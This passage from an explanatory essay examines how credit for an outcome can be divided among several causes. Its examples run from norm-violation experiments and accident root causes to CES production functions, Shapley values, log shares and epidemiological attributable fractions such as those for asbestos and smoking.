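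Icard and colleagues suggest that people imagine alternatives to what happened, and that normal events come to mind more easily. If someone imagines Billy staying away, they check whether the detector would have stayed silent. If they imagine him coming in, they check whether that would set it off without relying on what Suzy actually did. Let *b* be the chance that they imagine Billy coming in and *s* the chance that they imagine Suzy coming in. The model then gives Billy's strength as a cause:

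both needed: (1 − *b*) + *b* × *s*

either enough: *b*

Suppose *s* is 0.8, and *b* is 0.8 when Billy follows the rule but 0.2 when he breaks it. When both people are needed, breaking the rule raises his causal strength from 0.84 to 0.96. When either is enough, breaking the rule lowers his causal strength from 0.8 to 0.2. If participants had simply blamed Billy for breaking the rule, we would expect higher ratings in both situations. Icard and colleagues accept that blame may still have an influence. Breaking a rule raised the rating less in the one story with a good outcome, perhaps because people don't like to give a wrongdoer credit.

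How much credit people give one cause also depends on how unusual the other cause was. In an earlier experiment by Kominsky and colleagues, Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than a set number. He gets heads and rolls 12. Participants gave the coin less credit when Alex needed a total above 11 than when he needed one above 2, although heads was equally necessary in both versions.

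Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, found evidence that people don't divide a fixed amount of credit among causes, so the unlikely roll may not have taken any credit from the coin. Their 1,000 participants read about two people, Sam and Brook, whose actions were both needed for an outcome. In one story, they take a library's last two copies of a new book, either by borrowing or stealing them.

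Sam's wrongdoing raised his own rating by 2.75 points on the seven-point scale when Brook had also done wrong, and by 2.30 when Brook had not. If causation were a fixed total, the other person's rating would have to fall by the same amounts. But it fell by only 0.43 points when that person had also done wrong, and by 0.88 when they had not. A second study, with 3,000 participants, found the same pattern for malfunctioning parts of a machine or a body. The researchers had to exclude another 2,060 people, partly for failing a check question, so that sample was less representative than its size suggests.

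These experiments measure how readily people call something a cause, not how much of an outcome it produced. In the pen story, the receptionist would have had a pen if either person had left theirs. Changing the department's rules changes the ratings but not that fact. The participants may still have been reasonable, because a rule can supply a comparison. If everyone had obeyed the rules, the assistant would still have taken a pen but the professor wouldn't have, so the professor's act explains the difference between that case and what happened. That doesn't make the professor's contribution to the shortage larger, since each of them took one of the two pens.

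### Whether accidents have a root cause

Accident investigators often look for a root cause, the underlying fault that explains the whole event. Richard Cook, a doctor who studied patient safety, argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that this is fundamentally wrong. He says hospitals, power stations and transport systems have so many layers of protection that no single fault can cause a disaster. Several small faults have to combine, each necessary but none sufficient on its own. Cook attributes the search for a root cause to a social and cultural need to blame someone or something specific.

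Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug. Two drugs with similar labels were on the same shelf, the pharmacist who usually checks orders was off sick, and a faulty scanner gave no warning. If any one of these conditions had been absent, the patient would have received the right drug. A report that gives "nurse error" as the root cause leaves out three causes that were just as necessary.

Cook's argument spread beyond medicine. In Kitchen Soap's *How Complex Systems Fail* (2009), an engineer who worked on large websites recommended it to everyone in the industry, but guessed that its point about root causes would be controversial. Kitchen Soap's *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) suggests that people may settle for one cause because the engineers who built or ran the system are uncomfortable talking about mistakes and want the investigation to end, or because the failure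 is too complex to keep in one's head.

Naming one cause can be justified even when several faults were necessary. A match needs several conditions to light, but we can still explain why one match lit and another didn't. If the labels, the shelf and the scanner had been the same for a year, and the pharmacist had never missed a day before, her absence might explain why the accident happened on Tuesday rather than Monday.

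But Cook also says that complex systems always contain faults and that these change constantly, which is less true of matches. Tuesday may therefore differ from Monday in half a dozen relevant ways, and no single difference will explain the accident. Even if we find only one difference, removing it may not make the system much safer, because the next accident will probably come from a different combination of faults. Cook adds that the usual remedies for human error make a system more complicated, which creates new ways for it to fail.

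Investigators still have to choose what to fix, because the hospital can't replace every scanner, redesign every label and hire more pharmacists all at once. But they don't need to name a root cause to make that choice. Since each fault was necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented this accident. The hospital can therefore compare what each change would cost and how many other accidents it would prevent. Moving one of the drugs to another shelf is cheap and protects patients from a mix-up by any nurse, while dismissing this nurse prevents only her own mix-ups. The shelf can be the best thing to change without being the main cause of the accident.

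### Testing a single-cause explanation

A single-cause explanation can be tested by comparing the outcome with a case that turned out differently and checking whether only one relevant factor differed. Suppose a baker says that old yeast ruined Tuesday's bread, whereas Monday's bread rose. The flour, recipe and oven were the same on both days, so none of them can explain the difference. But the yeast was old and the kitchen was cold only on Tuesday. Because two factors differed, the baker isn't yet justified in naming the yeast as the cause.

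She can find out more by baking two further loaves, changing one factor at a time:

| Fresh yeast, cold kitchen | Old yeast, warm kitchen | Why Tuesday's loaf was flat |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Flat | The old yeast |
| Flat | Rises | The cold |
| Flat | Flat | Either was enough |
| Rises | Rises | It took both |

If only the loaf with old yeast is flat, she was right to name one cause, though the test doesn't show what percentage of a good loaf comes from yeast. If both new loaves are flat, the old yeast and the cold kitchen were each enough to ruin Tuesday's bread, so fixing the yeast alone would not have saved it. If both rise, the old yeast and the cold did harm only in combination, and she needs to know how they work together before she can say how important either one is.

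## Work out how the factors combine

The baker's test can show that good bread needs both fresh yeast and a warm kitchen, but not what would happen if she used twice as much yeast, because that depends on how the factors combine. Four simple forms cover many cases.

When factors combine by addition, each adds its own amount. Suppose two bricklayers are building a wall. If one stays home, the wall still gets the other's bricks. If one doubles his output, the wall gains only the extra bricks he lays.

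When an outcome is the product of its factors, doubling any one factor doubles the outcome, and the outcome is zero if any factor is zero. The area of a rectangle is a product, and so are many results that depend on several stages in sequence. If 1,000 people visit a shop's website and 5 per cent of them buy something, the shop gets 50 orders. It would get 100 if either the number of visitors or the percentage who buy doubled, and none if either fell to zero.

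When factors combine as a minimum, the scarcest one sets the outcome. A company with ten buses and six drivers can run six buses at once, and with no drivers it can run none. If it has six drivers, doubling the number of buses has no effect, and doubling the number of drivers raises the number of buses it can run only to ten, because it has no more buses.

A factor with a threshold has to reach a certain level, and any more of it makes no difference. If the pass mark in an exam is 40, doubling a score from 15 to 30 still leaves a fail, doubling it from 30 to 60 turns a fail into a pass, and further marks don't change the result.

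Real outcomes often mix these forms. A café's takings are the number of customers times the average bill, and the number of customers is the sum of regulars and passers-by. If 60 of 100 customers are regulars, regulars make up 60 per cent of the customers. But the takings can't be split into a share from the number of customers and a share from the average bill, because neither produces any takings without the other.

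### One formula for several forms

Economists often want to describe how two factors combine without deciding in advance between a sum, a product and a minimum. Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, traces their usual formula to a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow:

Y = (aX₁^ρ + (1−a)X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the outcome, X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of the two factors, and *a* is a weight between 0 and 1. The number ρ (rho) determines the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one factor makes up for less of the other:

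σ = 1/(1−ρ)

The formula is called constant elasticity of substitution (CES) because σ stays the same whatever the amounts of the two factors.

When ρ is 1, the formula becomes the weighted sum aX₁ + (1−a)X₂. The factors are then perfect substitutes, and σ is infinite.

We can't use the formula when ρ is 0, because 1/ρ divides by zero, but we can find its limit as ρ approaches 0. For a very small ρ, X^ρ is roughly 1 + ρ ln X, where ln is the natural logarithm. Putting this into the formula and taking the logarithm of both sides gives, in the limit, ln Y = a ln X₁ + (1−a) ln X₂. So Y is the weighted product X₁^a × X₂^(1−a), and σ is 1.

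When ρ is a large negative number, Y depends mostly on the smaller factor. If X₁ is 1, X₂ is 10 and ρ is −10, then X₁^ρ is 1 but X₂^ρ is one ten-billionth. With *a* at 0.5, Y is 1.07, close to the smaller factor. As ρ falls further, Y approaches the minimum of X₁ and X₂, and σ approaches 0.

The table gives the outcome for several values of X₂, with *a* at 0.5 and X₁ fixed at 1:

| Form | X₂ = 0 | X₂ = 1 | X₂ = 10 | X₂ = 100 | Upper limit |
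|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (σ infinite) | 0.5 | 1 | 5.5 | 50.5 | None |
| σ = 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 4.33 | 30.25 | None |
| Product (σ = 1) | 0 | 1 | 3.16 | 10 | None |
| σ = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Minimum (σ = 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At σ = 0.5 the outcome cannot exceed 2, however large X₂ grows. Average speed works the same way. If you drive 30 miles at 30 miles an hour and the next 30 miles at 300, the trip takes an hour and six minutes, so you average about 55 miles an hour. Even if the second half took no time, the trip would still take an hour, and your average would be 60 miles an hour, twice your speed on the first half.

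Reducing X₁ also shows what σ measures. If both factors start at 1 and X₁ falls to 0.5, we would have to raise X₂ to 1.5 in a sum, or to 2 in a product, to bring the outcome back to 1. At σ = 0.5, no amount of X₂ would be enough.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the formula to AI research, with computing power and researchers' labour as the two factors. They point out that whenever σ is below 1, increasing one factor alone can raise total research effort only up to a limit. But that limit may be high. With X₁ fixed at 1 and equal weights, the limit is 2 when σ is 0.5, 16 when σ is 0.8 and 512 when σ is 0.9.

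The column for X₂ = 0 shows that both factors are necessary only if σ is 1 or less. Removing either one then reduces the outcome to zero, so Hebb's objection to an 80/20 split applies. If σ is more than 1, some of the outcome remains when one factor is removed.

The formula doesn't cover every case. It has no thresholds, and doubling both factors always doubles the outcome. Doubling both sides of a rectangle quadruples its area, but the product form with equal weights gives the square root of the area, which only doubles.

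### Elasticity

The elasticity of an outcome with respect to a factor is the percentage change in the outcome when that factor rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. Making a field 1 per cent wider makes its area 1 per cent larger, so the elasticity of area with respect to width is 1, as is its elasticity with respect to length.

This differs from the elasticity of substitution, and it can change as the factors change. In the table above, when both factors are 1, the elasticity for X₂ is 0.5 in the sum, in the product and when σ is 0.5, so someone who measured it only at that point could not tell these forms apart. When X₂ rises to 10, its elasticity is 0.91 in the sum, still 0.5 in the product, and only 0.09 when σ is 0.5. In the minimum it is zero, because X₁ limits the outcome.

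### Vary each factor alone, then both together

The most direct way to find the form is to change one factor, then the other, then both, and compare the results. Suppose a gardener has plots that each yield 10 kilograms of beans. She gives one plot extra water, another extra fertilizer and a third both. These are some of the results she might get, in kilograms:

| Extra water | Extra fertilizer | Both | What the results fit |
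|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 25 | A sum, because the gains of 5 and 10 add up to 15 |
| 15 | 20 | 30 | A product, because 1.5 times 2 is 3 |
| 15 | 10 | 20 | A minimum, with water the scarcer factor at first |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | A minimum with both equally scarce, or two thresholds |

Oceanographers use the same design. *Global analysis of ocean phytoplankton nutrient limitation reveals high prevalence of co-limitation* (Browning and Moore, 2023) collects experiments in which researchers added nutrients to seawater and measured the growth of phytoplankton, microscopic organisms that photosynthesize near the surface. In some places, adding one nutrient increased growth and adding a second increased it further. In others, nitrogen and iron increased growth only when added together.

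Testing only two levels of each factor doesn't always show how they combine. If beans grew only with both extra water and extra fertilizer, the gardener would need to try several amounts of each. A gradual rise in growth would suggest a minimum or something close to it, and a sudden jump would suggest a threshold.

The results may also fall between two forms. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014) uses figures from Hilt and colleagues on the risk of lung cancer, given here as cases per 10,000 people:

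| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 11 | 67 |
| Smokers | 95 | 450 |

Asbestos alone adds 56 cases per 10,000 people to the original 11, and smoking alone adds 84. If the effects added, people exposed to both would have 151 cases per 10,000. If the effects multiplied, the figure would be 67 × 95 ÷ 11, or 579. The actual figure is 450, so the combined effect is more than additive but less than multiplicative.

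The difference matters for deciding whom to protect first. If asbestos really causes the extra risk among exposed people, preventing exposure would avoid 355 cases per 10,000 smokers and only 56 per 10,000 non-smokers, so starting with smokers would save more lives. Comparing only the risk ratios could lead to the opposite choice, because asbestos multiplies the risk by 6.1 among non-smokers and by only 4.7 among smokers.

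### Why an interaction can vanish in logarithms

Whether two factors interact can depend on how we measure the outcome. In the earlier example of four rectangles, width and height interacted because increasing the width from 2 to 4 added 6 to the area of the short rectangle and 18 to the area of the tall one.

But the wider rectangle had exactly twice the area in both cases. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition:

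log(area) = log(width) + log(height)

If we measure the logarithm of a rectangle's area instead of the area itself, the interaction between width and height disappears. Doubling the width adds log 2, or about 0.301 in base 10, whatever the height. A rectangle without height still has no area, but the logarithmic scale leaves that case out because zero has no logarithm.

The reverse can also happen. If extra water adds 5 kilograms to any plot's yield, it doesn't interact with fertilizer when we measure yield in kilograms. But it multiplies a yield of 10 by 1.5 and a yield of 20 by only 1.25, so the two interact when we measure the logarithm of yield. *A Tutorial on Interaction* points out that if both factors affect the outcome, they must interact on at least one of these scales. A reported interaction therefore tells us little unless we also know the scale.

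Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, found this effect in data on about 300,000 people in Britain. They combined many genetic variants into a score for predicting height. When they measured height in centimetres, the score had a greater effect in men than in women, but when they used the logarithm of height, they could not detect a difference. Men are taller on average, so a variant that makes everyone 1 per cent taller adds more centimetres to a man.

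A study of 32 traits found 188 interactions between genetic scores and sex, but 23.4 per cent of them were no longer statistically significant on a logarithmic scale. Most of the interactions for testosterone remained significant, which makes sense because men and women regulate the hormone differently.

Some interactions remain however the outcome is rescaled, as long as larger outcomes stay larger. In Northcott's greenhouse example, the new strain of plant raised the yield in the old greenhouse but lowered it in the new one. The strain's effect differs between the greenhouses on every such scale, because this kind of rescaling can't turn a fall into a rise.

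### Factors that cause one another

So far we have assumed that one factor can change while the other stays the same. Suppose instead that a carpenter always makes panels half as high as they are wide. Panels 2, 4 and 6 feet wide are then 1, 2 and 3 feet high, with areas of 2, 8 and 18 square feet. Every difference in area comes from the carpenter's choice of width, which also determines the height, but a panel still needs height to have any area.

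When the carpenter increases the width from 2 feet to 4, the area rises by 6 square feet. If he had kept the height at 1 foot, it would have risen by only 2. The other 4 come from the extra height that his rule produces. Both 6 and 2 are correct answers to questions about the effect of width. Someone who wants to know what happens under the carpenter's rule needs the first figure, while someone who plans to break the rule by keeping the height fixed needs the second.

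The measurements of these panels are not enough to work out how width and height combine. The areas fit width × height, half the square of the width, and twice the square of the height equally well. The carpenter has never made a panel for which these formulas give different areas, such as one 4 feet wide and 1 foot high.

### Why observation may not separate the factors

Data on companies, countries or oceans often have the same problem because the factors vary together. In Browning and Moore's data, latitude accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in water temperature. After researchers added nutrients, phytoplankton grew fastest in warm water at low latitudes, so either latitude or temperature might have explained the pattern. When the researchers allowed for the maximum growth expected at each temperature, no clear trend with latitude remained. That suggests temperature was responsible,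 but they needed separate knowledge of how temperature affects growth to make the adjustment.

If two factors grow at the same rate, the data may contain almost no information about how they combine. In the CES formula, raising both X₁ and X₂ from 1 to 10 gives an outcome of 10 whatever the value of σ. Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, reports a calculation for 1947 to 1960, when capital (such as machinery and buildings) grew about 3 percentage points a year faster than the labour force. Even then, using a σ of 0.5 instead of 1 would have changed predicted output growth by only about 0.01 percentage points a year. Nerlove also found that small changes in the period or definitions could produce drastically different estimates of σ.

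The outcome can also affect the factors. A café with good takings can hire more waiters, who may then increase its takings. If we only observe that cafés with higher takings have more waiters, we can't tell how much of the relationship runs in each direction.

Something else may also affect both factors. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for AI research from how much computing power four companies used per employee as wages rose relative to the price of computing. A large increase might mean that computing power can easily replace labour. But researchers becoming better at using computers could also have raised both their wages and the computing power each of them used, even if neither factor could replace the other.

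To reduce this problem, Whitfill and Wu used differences in local wages for skilled workers, which affect what a company pays but probably not how its research works. Their results changed little, and the two versions of their model still gave conflicting estimates of σ. An experiment would avoid the problem by deliberately changing one factor, as the gardener does when she waters some plots and not others.

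### Outside the range of the data

Even a good experiment shows how factors combine only over the range it covers. *Non-Redfield, nutrient synergy and flexible internal elemental stoichiometry in a marine bacterium* compares a bacterium's growth with the growth predicted if only the more limiting nutrient, ammonium or phosphate, mattered. The predictions matched only when ammonium was very scarce. At higher concentrations, the bacteria mostly grew more than predicted.

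A threshold can go unnoticed for the same reason. If every student in a class scored above the pass mark, marks would appear to have no effect on passing.

When changes are small, a product can look like a sum. In the field of 50 metres by 40, adding a metre to both the length and the width adds 91 square metres, only one more than the separate gains of 40 and 50 combined. Someone who had seen only changes of this size might reasonably conclude that the effects add up. Doubling either side alone adds 2,000 square metres to the original 2,000, so they would expect doubling both to give 6,000 square metres, but it would give 8,000.

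## Calculate shares, and see how far they depend on the method

When factors add together, we can find their shares by counting what each one added, but when they multiply, different methods give different shares.

A rectangle 3 metres wide and 4 metres high has an area of 12 square metres. Hebb's measure, the loss when a factor is removed, gives each side a share of 100 per cent, so the shares add up to 200 per cent.

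The Shapley value always gives shares that add up to 100 per cent. Each factor's share is based on the effect it adds, averaged over every order in which the factors could be introduced. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the method in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. For the rectangle, we start with no width and no height. If we introduce the width first, it adds nothing, because a rectangle without height has no area, and the height then adds 12. In the other order, the height adds nothing and the width adds 12. Width and height therefore each add 6 on average, or 50 per cent of the area.

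A rectangle 1 metre wide and 100 metres high also gets 50 per cent for each side, as does every other rectangle. The result reflects only that there are two factors and that both are necessary. The shares also depend on how we count the factors. If we count genes and environment as the two factors necessary for an oak's height, each gets 50 per cent. If we split environment into nitrogen, rainfall and carbon dioxide, the share for genes falls to 25 per cent, although the tree is the same.

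### Whether the longer side contributes more

Tredoux rejects Hebb's comparison and doesn't accept that the sides must contribute equally. He says that once we know the sides are 3 and 4, we can compare them as proportions of the area, and that the side of length 4 contributes more because 4/12 is greater than 3/12.

Tredoux sees nothing special about multiplication, because logarithms turn a product into a sum. He therefore considers the rectangle to be the same problem as Hercules standing on a scale with a bee on his nose. The exact reading depends on both, but Hercules obviously contributes far more. Tredoux also thinks we know that the volume of the Alaska oil pipeline is due more to its great length than to its modest diameter.

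Tredoux is right that equal necessity doesn't imply equal importance. Necessity concerns what happens when a factor is absent, and two factors can be alike in that respect but differ in others. But his fractions are not shares of the area. They add up to 7/12 instead of 1, and dividing 3 metres by 12 square metres gives 0.25 per metre, which isn't a proportion. Because both fractions have the same denominator, comparing them only shows that 4 is more than 3. Showing that the longer side contributes more would take a further argument, and one obvious test suggests the opposite, since an extra metre on the shorter side would add more area, as with the field of 50 by 40 metres.

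Logarithms seem more promising, because with them the parts really do add up to the whole. We could then define the width's share as log 3 ÷ log 12, or 44.2 per cent. Tredoux doesn't calculate this percentage, but it is the natural way to get a share from his argument. Unfortunately, it depends on the unit of length:

| Unit | Width | Height | Area | Width's log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metres | 3 | 4 | 12 | 44.2% |
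| Centimetres | 300 | 400 | 120,000 | 48.8% |
| Kilometres | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.000012 | 51.3% |

In kilometres, the shorter side gets the larger share. If we used a unit 3 metres long, the width would be 1, and its share would be zero because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The log shares of a single rectangle compare it with a square whose sides are one unit long, so changing the unit changes the square.

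Weights don't have this problem, because changing the unit doesn't change their shares. If Hercules weighs 100 kilograms and the bee a tenth of a gram, he supplies 99.9999 per cent of the total in kilograms or pounds. If the bee flies away, the scale still shows his weight. Taking logarithms turns the rectangle's area into a sum, but it doesn't give either side an area of its own.

Tredoux's direct comparison of the two sides gives the same result in metres (3 is less than 4) and centimetres (300 is less than 400), but only because both sides are lengths. Suppose 100 customers at a café spend £5 each. In pounds, the number of customers would contribute more to the takings, because 100 is more than 5. In pence, the average bill would contribute more, because 500 is more than 100. Genes and environment have no common unit either, so this method can't rank their importance for one person. For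 people, Tredoux relies on estimates for whole populations, which concern variation.

His remark about the pipeline is still plausible, perhaps because we compare the pipeline with ordinary pipes. Suppose it is 1,000 times as long as another pipe and twice as wide. Doubling the diameter quadruples the volume, so the pipeline holds 4,000 times as much. The length contributes a factor of 1,000 and the diameter a factor of only 4, so the length accounts for more of the difference. If the other pipe were just as long but half as wide, the diameter would account for all of the difference.

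### Dividing a change

A change is easier to divide among its causes than a single outcome is, because a change has a starting point. Suppose a rectangle 2 metres wide and 3 metres high grows until it is 4 metres wide and 9 metres high. Its area rises from 6 square metres to 36. How much of the extra 30 square metres is due to the width?

If the width changes first, the area rises from 6 to 4 × 3 = 12, so the width adds 6. The height then adds the other 24. If the height changes first, the area rises from 6 to 2 × 9 = 18, so the height adds 12 and the width then adds 18. The Shapley value is the average of the two orders:

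| Method | Width adds | Height adds | Width's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width first | 6 | 24 | 20% |
| Height first | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Shapley value | 12 | 18 | 40% |

Drawing the small rectangle in one corner of the large one shows why the answers differ. The extra area has three parts. A 2 by 3 metre strip beside the small rectangle needs only the extra width, and a 2 by 6 metre strip above it needs only the extra height. The piece in the far corner, also 2 by 6 metres, needs both. This piece is the interaction, and the methods in the table differ only in how they divide its 12 square metres. Changing the sides one after the other assigns all of it to the side that changes last, while the Shapley value assigns half to each.

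Even if we know which side changed first, we may not know which figure to use. Suppose a farmer widened a field of this shape in 2010 and lengthened it in 2020. The widening added 6 square metres at the time. But if he had never widened the field, it would now cover 18 square metres instead of 36, so the widening adds 18 today. Both figures are correct, so the choice depends on which one he wants to know.

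Log shares avoid the question of order. The log share of a factor is the logarithm of its growth multiple divided by the logarithm of the outcome's growth multiple. The width has doubled and the area is six times as large, so the width's log share is

log 2 ÷ log 6 = 0.301 ÷ 0.778 = 38.7 per cent.

The height has tripled, so its log share is log 3 ÷ log 6, or 61.3 per cent. Put another way, the area has doubled about 2.58 times, and the change in width accounts for one of those doublings. The order of the changes doesn't affect these shares, because doubling the width doubles the area whatever the height is.

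These shares also don't depend on units. The width doubled whether we measure it in metres (2 to 4) or centimetres (200 to 400). Changing the unit multiplies the old and new widths by the same number, which cancels when we divide the new width by the old. The single rectangle had no old width to divide by, so the unit didn't cancel.

The 40 per cent from the Shapley value and the 38.7 per cent from logarithms correspond to different ways the rectangle could grow. When both sides grow together, each small increase in width adds a thin strip as tall as the rectangle is at that moment. If each side grows by a fixed number of metres a year, the strips have an average height of 6 metres, halfway between 3 and 9, so the 2 metres of extra width add 12 square metres, or 40 per cent of the growth. If each side instead grows by a fixed percentage a year, the strips have an average height of about 5.8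 metres, so the extra width adds about 11.6 square metres, or 38.7 per cent.

Log shares can't describe growth from zero, because zero has no logarithm. They can also exceed 100 per cent or be negative when factors move in opposite directions. If the width doubles while the height falls by a quarter, the area rises by half, and the log shares are 171 per cent for the width and −71 per cent for the height. If the height halves instead, the area stays the same, so there is no growth to divide.

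### What the Shapley value assumes

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all of these conditions:

- The amounts for all the factors add up to the whole change.
- A factor that never affects the outcome gets nothing.
- Two factors get the same amount if exchanging one for the other never affects the outcome.
- When an outcome is the sum of two others, a factor's amount in the total is the sum of its amounts in the parts.

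Log shares don't satisfy the last condition. Suppose two rectangles are each 2 metres wide and 3 metres high, and one grows to 4 by 9 while the other grows to 4 by 3. Log shares attribute 11.6 square metres of the first rectangle's growth to the width, and all 6 of the second's, for a total of 17.6. But if we stack the rectangles and treat them as one, the area rises from 12 to 48 square metres, and the width's log share is half of that increase, or 18. The width's Shapley value is 18 either way.

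To calculate the Shapley value, we also have to know what the outcome would have been with every combination of the factors' old and new values. Two factors have four combinations and ten have 1,024. For a rectangle, we can calculate these outcomes with a formula, but for a war or a company's success, we would have to guess most of them.

The conditions are sensible for dividing money. If three partners earn £30,000 together, they have to pay out the whole sum, and each can expect the same treatment as the others. It is less clear why the shares given to causes should meet these conditions. The first condition rules out Hebb's total of 200 per cent without showing that he was wrong. No experiment could show that half of the corner piece belongs to the width. Dividing it equally is a convention, though a reasonable one for someone who wants to treat both factors alike.

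The result can depend on how we list the factors, even when we start from a real rectangle instead of zero. Suppose the rectangle is a brick wall whose height tripled because it now has 50 per cent more rows and each brick is twice as tall. If we count rows and brick height as separate factors, the width's Shapley share falls from 40 per cent to 38.3 per cent, while its log share remains 38.7 per cent.

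The Shapley value also does not account for any influence that one factor has on another. Consider a carpenter who always makes panels half as high as they are wide, and who enlarges a panel from 2 feet by 1 to 4 feet by 2. Whichever dimension is changed first adds 2 square feet and the other adds 4, so the Shapley value, which averages over both orders, gives width and height 3 square feet each. But the carpenter's choice of width determined the height, so the whole increase came from that choice.

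Finally, the result depends on the scale. If we apply the Shapley value to the logarithm of the area, width gets 38.7 per cent, exactly its log share. The Shapley value is therefore a fair way to divide a total once we have chosen the factors, the starting point and the scale, but it doesn't show whether those choices describe how the causes worked.

### Attributable fractions

Epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, often want to know how many cases they could prevent by removing one cause. The attributable fraction is the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without a given exposure, such as smoking:

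attributable fraction = (rate with exposure − rate without it) ÷ rate with exposure

This percentage is definite and useful, but the percentages for several causes need not add up to 100. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman's model of causation explains why. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe diseases much as Mackie described the house fire. They call each complete combination of conditions a sufficient cause, and each condition in it a component cause.

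The usual diagram shows each sufficient cause as a pie and its component causes as slices. The size of a slice doesn't represent a share of the disease, because the pie is incomplete if any slice is missing. If a case needed four component causes, preventing any of the four would have prevented it, so the case counts toward the attributable fraction of each.

Rothman and Greenland give invented rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people per year:

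| | Don't drink alcohol | Drink alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

Among people who both smoke and drink, the rate is 12. If they didn't smoke it would be 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75 per cent. If they didn't drink it would be 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of every 12, or 67 per cent. The two shares add up to 142 per cent because cases that needed both causes are counted in each.

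In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health suggested that up to 40 per cent of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for so much cancer that less than 40 per cent was left. Rothman and Greenland point out that this reply assumes each cancer has only one cause. The estimate may still have been too high, but the critics could not show that by subtracting the shares of other causes.

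A well-known table by the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto may have encouraged this mistake. According to *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health* (Krieger, 2017), their 1981 estimates attributed 30 per cent of cancer deaths to tobacco and 35 per cent to diet, and the known causes added up to 97 per cent. Doll and Peto had warned readers not to add the figures, but many people took the table as dividing up all cancer deaths. When Peto published nearly the same figures in 1985, he gave the total as "200 or more" and explained that the figures came to about 100 by coincidence.

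Attributable fractions can add up to less than 100 per cent when the list of causes is incomplete. Krieger's claim that their total must exceed 100 per cent when a disease has several causes is therefore too strong. If half of all cases come from one exposure and a tenth from another, and no case involves both, the total is 60 per cent. With two exposures, the total exceeds 100 per cent only when the cases caused by both outnumber the cases caused by neither.

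An attributable fraction also differs from a share of variance. Krieger recounts that in 2015 Cristian Tomasetti and Bert Vogelstein found that cancer was more common in tissues whose stem cells divide more often. Cell division explained 65 per cent of the variation in risk among tissues, and they concluded that only a third of the variation was attributable to environment or inheritance. Critics imagined a new poison that doubled the risk of every cancer. Half of all cases would then be attributable to the poison, but cell division would still explain 65 per cent of the variation, because every tissue's risk would have doubled.

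### Fully genetic and fully dietary

Phenylketonuria is an extreme case of overlap. The brain damage requires both a faulty gene and enough phenylalanine, a component of protein, in the diet. All of the damage is therefore attributable to genes, and all of it is also attributable to diet.

This doesn't mean the gene has a fixed importance. In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, Greenland and Robins (1988) point out that the fraction of all severe intellectual disability attributable to the phenylketonuria gene would approach zero in a population where everyone ate very little phenylalanine. The gene would work as before, but it would rarely be combined with the other component cause, phenylalanine in the diet.

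Rothman and Greenland describe chickens that develop yellow shanks only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the colour in only one of them and attributes it to genes. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and attributes the colour to diet. Each is right about the differences in his own flock, but every bird with yellow shanks needed both the genes and the corn.

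### Asbestos and smoking

The most famous real example is lung cancer among American insulation workers, many of whom had handled asbestos for decades. Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman (1979), in *Asbestos Exposure, Cigarette Smoking and Death Rates*, compared these workers with people who had not been exposed to asbestos at work. VCU (Virginia Commonwealth University) reprints the results as lung cancer deaths per 100,000 man-years, adjusted for age:

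| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 11 | 58 |
| Smokers | 123 | 602 |

If the differences are entirely due to smoking and asbestos, the rate among asbestos workers who smoked would have been 58 instead of 602 without smoking. The fraction attributable to smoking is therefore (602 − 58) ÷ 602, or 90.4 per cent. Their rate would have been 123 without asbestos, so the fraction attributable to asbestos is (602 − 123) ÷ 602, or 79.6 per cent. The two fractions add up to 170 per cent.

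We can divide the rate of 602 much as we divided the rectangle. The background rate is 11, asbestos alone adds 47, smoking alone adds 112, and the remaining 432 occur only with both exposures. This interaction makes up 72 per cent of the deaths and counts towards both attributable fractions. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* makes the same division using risks relative to unexposed non-smokers. It splits a 53-fold risk into 1 for the background, 10 for smoking, 4 for asbestos and 38 for the interaction.

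If we want shares that add up to 100 per cent, we have to decide what to do with the 432. These are the possible shares of the 591 deaths above the background rate:

| Method | Asbestos | Smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Add asbestos first | 8.0% | 92.0% |
| Add smoking first | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| Shapley value | 44.5% | 55.5% |
| Logarithms, asbestos first | 41.5% | 58.5% |
| Logarithms, smoking first | 39.7% | 60.3% |

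The same four death rates can thus support a claim that asbestos accounts for 8 per cent of the excess deaths or 81 per cent, depending on the order in which the two causes are added. The order matters much less if the shares are calculated from the logarithms of the rates, because the two risks nearly multiply. But those percentages are shares of the proportional increase in the death rate, and someone who wants to know how many deaths could be prevented needs to count deaths.

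The rates are uncertain. In a table by Muscat (1995), only 4 of the study's 276 lung cancer cases among insulation workers appear to be people who had never smoked, so the rate of 58 could be far from the true one. Smoking's attributable fraction would be 95 per cent if the true rate were half as high and 81 per cent if it were twice as high. In both cases, the fractions for smoking and asbestos would still total well over 100 per cent.

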